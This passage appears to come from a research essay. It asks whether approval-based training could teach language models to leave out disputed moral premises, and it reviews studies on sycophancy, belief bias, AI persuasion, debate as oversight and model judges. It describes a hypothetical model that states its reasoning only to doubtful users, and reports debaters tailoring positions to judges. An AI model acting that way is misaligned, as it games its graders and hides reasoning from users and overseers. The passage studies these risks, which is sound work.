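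Another model might recommend policy A to everyone, but state the principle behind the recommendation only to users who seem doubtful. Supporters would get the argument with the gap and fill it themselves, or never notice it. The conjecture predicts this behaviour, but a test for sycophancy would not detect it, because the recommendation never changes.

Sycophancy is also easier to detect than a missing premise. Researchers can test for it by changing the user's stated opinion and seeing whether the model's conclusion changes. To find a missing premise, they first have to decide which premise the argument needs, and trained annotators often disagree about that.

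Sycophancy therefore supports the conjecture only indirectly. It shows that approval can depend on what graders already think and that models respond to clues about their readers, but not that graders prefer an incomplete argument to a complete one for the same conclusion.

### Scores that depend on the conclusion

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared the scores that reward models gave to left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Nearly all the models scored left-leaning statements higher overall, including models trained only to give true statements higher scores. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on tax.

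These were bare statements, not arguments, so there were no premises to leave out. A general preference for arguments in favour of policy A would be like belief bias, and would not by itself encourage omissions. The conjecture requires a particular combination of effects, which researchers could measure by scoring short and explicit arguments for both policies:

$$\big[r(A, \text{short}) - r(A, \text{explicit})\big] - \big[r(B, \text{short}) - r(B, \text{explicit})\big]$$

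Here $r$ is the reward model's score. If every argument for A gets an extra point, the point cancels out in the first bracket. If leaving out the principle raises the score by 0.3 for A and lowers it by 0.1 for B, the result is 0.4. A positive result over many matched pairs of arguments would mean that leaving out the principle raises the score more when the reward model favours the conclusion. The test needs no new human graders, but it wouldn't show whether the original graders had filled the gaps.

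For *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a language model scored how utilitarian models' arguments about moral dilemmas were, meaning how far they judged actions by their overall consequences. To check these scores, the researchers had online participants rate about 1% of the arguments. The correlation between the scores and people's average ratings was 0.58, so people can tell roughly how much a moral argument relies on consequences, even if they can't state its principle. The researchers didn't compare ratings from people who agreed with an argument's conclusion with ratings from people who didn't, so the study doesn't show whether belief bias affected the ratings.

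### Persuasive answers contain more, not less

Persuasive models seem to say a lot, which might not be expected if leaving things out were generally a good way to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters moved ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

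The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The researchers attribute the advantage to the larger quantity of information AI can provide.

This counts against the idea that shorter arguments win because readers fill in the gaps. But it doesn't show that stating a moral principle helps, since the extra words could all have been facts, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information. Making more factual claims may not be enough on its own. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more of them per conversation but did not reliably become more persuasive.

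The participants also reported whether they agreed with a policy, whereas graders judge whether the argument for it is good. A person can be persuaded by an argument she considers weak, or approve of one that doesn't change her mind because she already agrees. The AI systems' advantage over people was 8.7 points among listeners who began fairly opposed to the policy, but only 3.7 among those who began fairly supportive, perhaps partly because supporters had less room to move. According to the conjecture, omission helps an argument mainly with readers who already agree, and they are the readers among whom an experiment on persuasion has the least change to measure.

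### The untested link

No published study appears to have measured whether models omit more premises when their graders would fill them in. The last step of the conjecture is therefore untested, as is the claim that approval training strengthens this effect.

Researchers could start with Chatbot Arena's records, which contain many pairs of answers to the same question. In some pairs, both answers probably reach the same moral conclusion but only one states the principle behind it. If people choose the answer without the principle more often than its length and style would predict, then leaving out the principle can make real graders more likely to prefer an answer. The conjecture also predicts that this preference is stronger among people who share the conclusion, and some voters' prompts will reveal their views. The hard part would be labelling the missing premises, since Pastor and Oostdijk's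 annotators often disagreed about them even in short tweets.

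## Tests of ways to reduce the bias or expose the gap

A grader who accepts bad arguments for conclusions she likes is a problem even if no model learns to exploit her. Psychologists have tried for more than thirty years to correct this bias, and AI researchers have recently tried having two AI systems argue in front of the judge. Most of this work concerns belief bias, and gap-filling needs an additional remedy.

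### Better instructions

In 1992, Newstead and colleagues reported an experiment in which extra instructions about logical necessity seemed to reduce belief bias. *Debiasing by instruction* (1994) describes three follow-up experiments. The bias persisted in the first two, which used instructions stressing logical necessity, even though the second copied the 1992 conditions exactly. The third used elaborate instructions that did not mention necessity. These significantly reduced the influence of belief, but the paper concludes that instructions cannot eliminate it.

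Even this partial success may not reflect better reasoning. *Debiasing Reasoning* (Crane, 2015) reports that Heit and Rotello repeated the experiment and analysed the results with signal detection theory. The instructions changed people's response bias but not their discrimination.

The 1983 data can illustrate what such a change might do. In Experiment 3, people accepted 91% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and 67% of the invalid ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.90. Suppose that instructions removed their readiness to say "yes" ($C = 0$) without changing $d'$. They would then accept 33% of the invalid arguments instead of 67%, but they would also accept only 67% of the valid ones instead of 91%. Their overall accuracy would rise from 62% to 67%, although they would be no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

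This makes it harder to interpret any remedy tested only by counting correct answers. Caravona, Macchi and colleagues, in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, treat the problem as one of communication and report that a subtle change in the task's wording strongly improved accuracy. They also say that earlier successes in reducing the bias failed to replicate. Crane raises the same difficulty about a 2013 study in which feedback and practice improved performance on syllogisms, because without a signal detection analysis nobody can tell which component of performance improved.

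Paying graders for correct answers is unlikely to be enough. Crane's review places belief bias among the errors that come from automatic associations, and concludes that incentives don't help with these errors. On one task about probabilities, incentives made people's answers worse.

### Perspective-taking and training

Another approach is to have people judge an argument from someone else's perspective. In an experiment with 93 undergraduates, some participants rated arguments about climate change as a climate scientist would before giving their own ratings, while the others gave only their own. Taking the scientist's perspective eliminated belief bias for weak arguments but not for strong ones.

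It is unclear whose perspective a grader should take on policy A. An epidemiologist could judge the forecast of deaths, but has no special authority on whether deaths should settle the choice. Taking an opponent's perspective can backfire, though it might seem fairer. In three experiments, a total of 2,734 participants wrote arguments for a view they rejected. Those who imagined themselves as someone who held the view became less receptive to it than those who didn't, apparently because their arguments appealed to the other person's values rather than their own. This result may matter less for grading, since a grader doesn't have to change her mind about policy A.

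According to Crane, a 1984 study found that asking people to consider that the opposite conclusion might be true was more effective than telling them to be unbiased. But advising people to test several hypotheses did little to reduce belief bias in syllogisms.

*Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies in which people learned about the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples give more reliable averages than small ones, and then judged everyday arguments. Belief bias disappeared when they had to justify their judgments in writing but remained when they used a rating scale, which matters for how developers collect grades.

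Choosing between two answers is more like using the rating scale, because graders usually give no reason. Developers could ask for a written justification first, but the two studies don't show that writing one would correct the choice that follows. A grader might write a careful paragraph and then choose the answer she liked anyway.

Short training has limits. Participants in Gampa's second study did barely better than guessing on political arguments, even after practice with feedback. Ghasemi and colleagues call the evidence on training contradictory, although they cite studies in which the benefits lasted for months. A serious course takes a long time. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, students spent a semester diagramming arguments from academic texts, with at least ten hours of practice a week. Better reasoning might not remove the bias either, since belief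 swayed the best reasoners in Wolfe and Kurby's third experiment about as much as it swayed everyone else.

### Changing what the judge sees

In the 1983 experiments, belief bias was weakest among people who began with the premises. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task*, tried to direct people's attention to either the premises or the conclusion, but this did not change the influence of belief. The 1983 pattern probably arose because people who reason more carefully tend to start with the premises, rather than because starting there makes people careful. Showing the premises first may still be sensible, since showing the conclusion first made people's reasoning worse in one condition.

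Showing two arguments together has had a larger effect. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014), participants saw two syllogisms at once and chose the valid one, so a general readiness to say "valid" couldn't affect their choice. The first two experiments showed no sign of belief bias. In the third, participants could see only one set of premises at a time. Belief then affected their accuracy, which was higher for unbelievable conclusions than for believable ones. Two further experiments replicated this result.

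When a grader compares two answers that both recommend policy A, liking policy A gives her no reason to prefer either one. This helps against belief bias but not against gap-filling. A supporter who compares the short policy argument with the version that states the principle may silently supply the principle to the short one. Both arguments then seem complete to her, and she may choose the short one because it is shorter.

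### Writing down every bridging premise

A grader could expose the gap by refusing to pass an argument until all its bridging premises are written out. She would look for a situation in which the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false. If she found one, she would add a premise that rules it out, and repeat this until none was left. She would ask whether the premises are true only after that.

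For the policy argument, the first such situation is the familiar one in which policy A confines everybody for two years. Adding the principle that a government ought to choose the policy that prevents more deaths rules it out. But the principle covers only a government that must choose between two policies. Perhaps this one could adopt some policy C, which would save more people than either. A strict check therefore needs another premise, which everyone has so far taken from the description of the situation:

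> The government must choose between policy A and policy B.
>
> Policy A would prevent more deaths than policy B.
>
> When a government must choose between two policies, it ought to adopt the one that would prevent more deaths.
>
> So the government ought to adopt policy A.

Someone who puts saving lives above everything and someone who puts freedom first can now agree that the conclusion follows, and can see that they disagree about the third sentence. Before the check, one would have said that the argument worked and the other that it didn't, and neither verdict would have shown why. The check doesn't settle which of them is right. A milder principle wouldn't settle it either, because they would then disagree about whether A and B are equal in other respects.

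If developers adopted this check and rewarded only validity, a model could pass every time by adding a bare conditional ("if A would prevent more deaths, the government ought to adopt A") or an absurdly strong principle. If they combined validity and the grader's agreement with the premises into a single score, the model could again lose approval for stating a disputed principle. It would be safer to record the two judgments separately, and to lower the validity score when a premise is missing but not when the grader merely disagrees with one.

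The check also depends on graders doing it properly, and participants in the 2002 experiments made little use of the bridging premises they were shown. Pastor and Oostdijk's estimate of eight minutes per tweet suggests that the check would be slow.

### Having a program fill and test the gap

Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, automate both filling in an argument's missing premises and checking the result. Given a stated premise and a claim, a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, writes one to three short sentences leading from one to the other. A second program translates all the sentences into logical formulas. Because people often word the same idea differently, a third program treats parts of the formulas as equivalent if their wording is similar enough, so that a walking tiger counts as a moving one. Finally, a logical solver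 checks whether the claim follows from the premises, which it does if accepting them while denying the claim would be a contradiction.

They tested this on two collections. One is the 2018 test by Habernal and colleagues, where only one of each argument's two candidate premises supports the claim. The other consists of short stories, where the "premise" is the first event, the "claim" is a later one, and the missing piece explains how one led to the other. The table shows how often the system judged that the claim followed, for 250 items per setting where the correct answer was that it did:

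| Premises added | Stories | Arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The collection's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated sentence | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated sentences | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated sentences | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The first row is a reason for caution, because the system accepted about half the stories and more than a quarter of the arguments before anyone had filled the gap. Adding the collections' own premises made almost no difference. One such premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from the speaker's work, offered as evidence that comment sections have not failed. The premise gives the conclusion some support but doesn't make it follow, so a strict logical test should not accept the argument.

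A system that called every argument valid would score 100% in this table. Feng and Hunter also tested their system on sets with roughly equal numbers of claims that followed and claims that didn't, and reported an F1 score. This score combines how often the system's "follows" verdicts were right with how often it recognised a claim that did follow. With three generated sentences, its best F1 score was 0.67 for stories and 0.58 for arguments. Answering "follows" every time on a balanced set would score 0.67. The system did better at recognising claims that did not follow, with best scores of 0.75 and 0.72, but it is not yet reliable enough to grade arguments.

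The method also risks charitable invention. The language model is instructed to write steps that end with the claim, with no option to answer that no sensible premise would connect the stated reason to it. The model is also instructed to write another chain that leads to a neutral or opposite conclusion, and it does so. Feng and Hunter then label the claim as following from the first chain because that is what they asked for. Their introductory example shows how little such a premise may add. The weather report predicts rain, the claim is that you should take an umbrella, and the added premise is that if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella.

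Given the policy argument, such a system would probably add a premise about a government's duty to protect life, whether or not the writer believed it. A grader could use the added premises as a list of what she would have to accept. But if she saw only the verdict that the argument was valid, she would be even less likely to notice the gap than if she had filled it herself.

### Letting two systems argue

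An opponent has more reason than a neutral program to point out what an argument leaves unsaid. In AI debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers to a question and criticise each other's arguments, and a judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with AI advisers, which they could question. There were 448 sessions of each kind, with these percentages of correct judgments:

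| Judges | Method | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. By the end, debate was ahead of the single adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges but by only 4.7 points among sceptics, and that smaller lead could easily be chance.

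One-sided help did a lot of harm in the sessions with a single adviser. Judges kept a wrong first answer 81% of the time when the adviser supported it, and abandoned a right one about half the time when the adviser opposed it. Even in debates, judges who were very confident in a wrong first answer corrected it only a third of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied less politically charged topics, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever been in service. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but was almost unchanged after advice from a single adviser (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

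The two groups started at different levels of accuracy, however. With only two possible answers, guessing would give 50%. People who began at 41.3% could therefore have improved by nearly 9 points, more than half of their improvement, if they had simply become confused and started guessing. Those with a single adviser could not have gained in this way. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

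A judge may trust the AI system itself as well as believe a particular answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions in the study. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, a drop in accuracy one third as large on the rest would cancel the gain. Such a drop could happen, for instance, if good arguments for the wrong answer made people doubt a correct one. In a second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

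Debaters might also learn to choose positions that suit the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer defending the position that matched a description of the judge over the one that matched their own initial answers. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both debaters write each round at the same time.

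Rahman, Carro, Recchia and their colleagues all used questions with correct answers and scored judges on choosing those answers. In a debate about policy A, the advocate of B could ask why the number of deaths should settle the matter. Testing whether this helps would require a different measure, such as whether judges can state the missing principle afterwards. A debater who wants to win might also not point out the gap if her own argument has a similar one.

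### Judges from both sides

Developers could also change who judges the arguments. With the invented approval rates used earlier, a panel with equal numbers of policy A's supporters and opponents would reduce the advantage of leaving out the principle from 5.5 points to 2.5.

Developers could instead score each answer by its approval on the less favourable side. Both versions get less approval from opponents, 30% for the short one and 35% for the explicit one, so a model would score higher by stating the principle. But any answer that one side dislikes scores badly, however good it is, which might teach the model to avoid recommending anything. Neither way of scoring helps with assumptions that both sides share. If A's supporters and B's supporters all assume that the policies would affect only the forecast deaths, no one on the panel will ask about deaths from other causes.

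Letting judges talk to each other has had mixed results. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, compared Argentinian students who judged syllogisms alone with others who judged them in groups. In a study of 239 students, groups did better overall, but not significantly better on invalid syllogisms, where belief bias causes the most errors.

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing opposed panels, because theirs included judges with different starting beliefs. Combining the judgments by weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for any of their human panels. When similar judges discussed a question, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels. These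 were again factual questions, so the results don't show whether people from opposite sides would find the missing premise in each other's arguments.

Another safeguard is to give the same grader matched arguments for opposite conclusions. Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment used such pairs, but only to measure the bias. Reversing only the conclusion works when the evidence is mixed, as theirs was. It would not work for the policy argument, because the fact that A would prevent more deaths is not a reason to adopt B, and a grader would be right to treat the two versions differently. The grader would need the mirror argument suggested earlier, that B should be adopted because it would confine fewer people. The forced-choice experiments give some hope that seeing both arguments together would help, although in those experiments one syllogism was valid and the other was not, whereas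 both policy arguments have a gap.

### Replacing the judge with a model

Language models are cheaper than people and can judge many more answers, so developers might prefer to use them as graders, but they may not be fairer. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. In most settings, model judges did not gain nearly as much as people did, and adding more models to a panel did not significantly help. The models had also started with far more correct answers than the human judges, so they had fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers that a debate could lead them to abandon.

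Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o imitate their human participants by giving it each person's age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other details. After debates, these imitation judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters had no information about them and 78.5% when the debaters had read their descriptions. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a description 69.8%. Letting debaters adapt to a judge's beliefs therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy in this test.

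It is less clear that the imitations reasoned like the people they imitated. After debates, they gave the same verdict as the corresponding person 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without any description. Chance agreement would be about 50%, since there were two possible verdicts. Developers who want a panel of supporters and opponents can't assume that a model told to be an opponent will raise the objections a real opponent would.

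These experiments asked models which factual claim was true, so a model could do well by knowing the answer. They don't show how well it would judge whether a conclusion follows, or whether agreeing with the conclusion would sway it. Developers could find out by giving a model judge valid and invalid arguments for both policies, each in a short and an explicit version. A model doesn't get tired after two hours, and if each argument goes into a fresh conversation, it can't adjust its verdict on the second policy to match what it said about the first.
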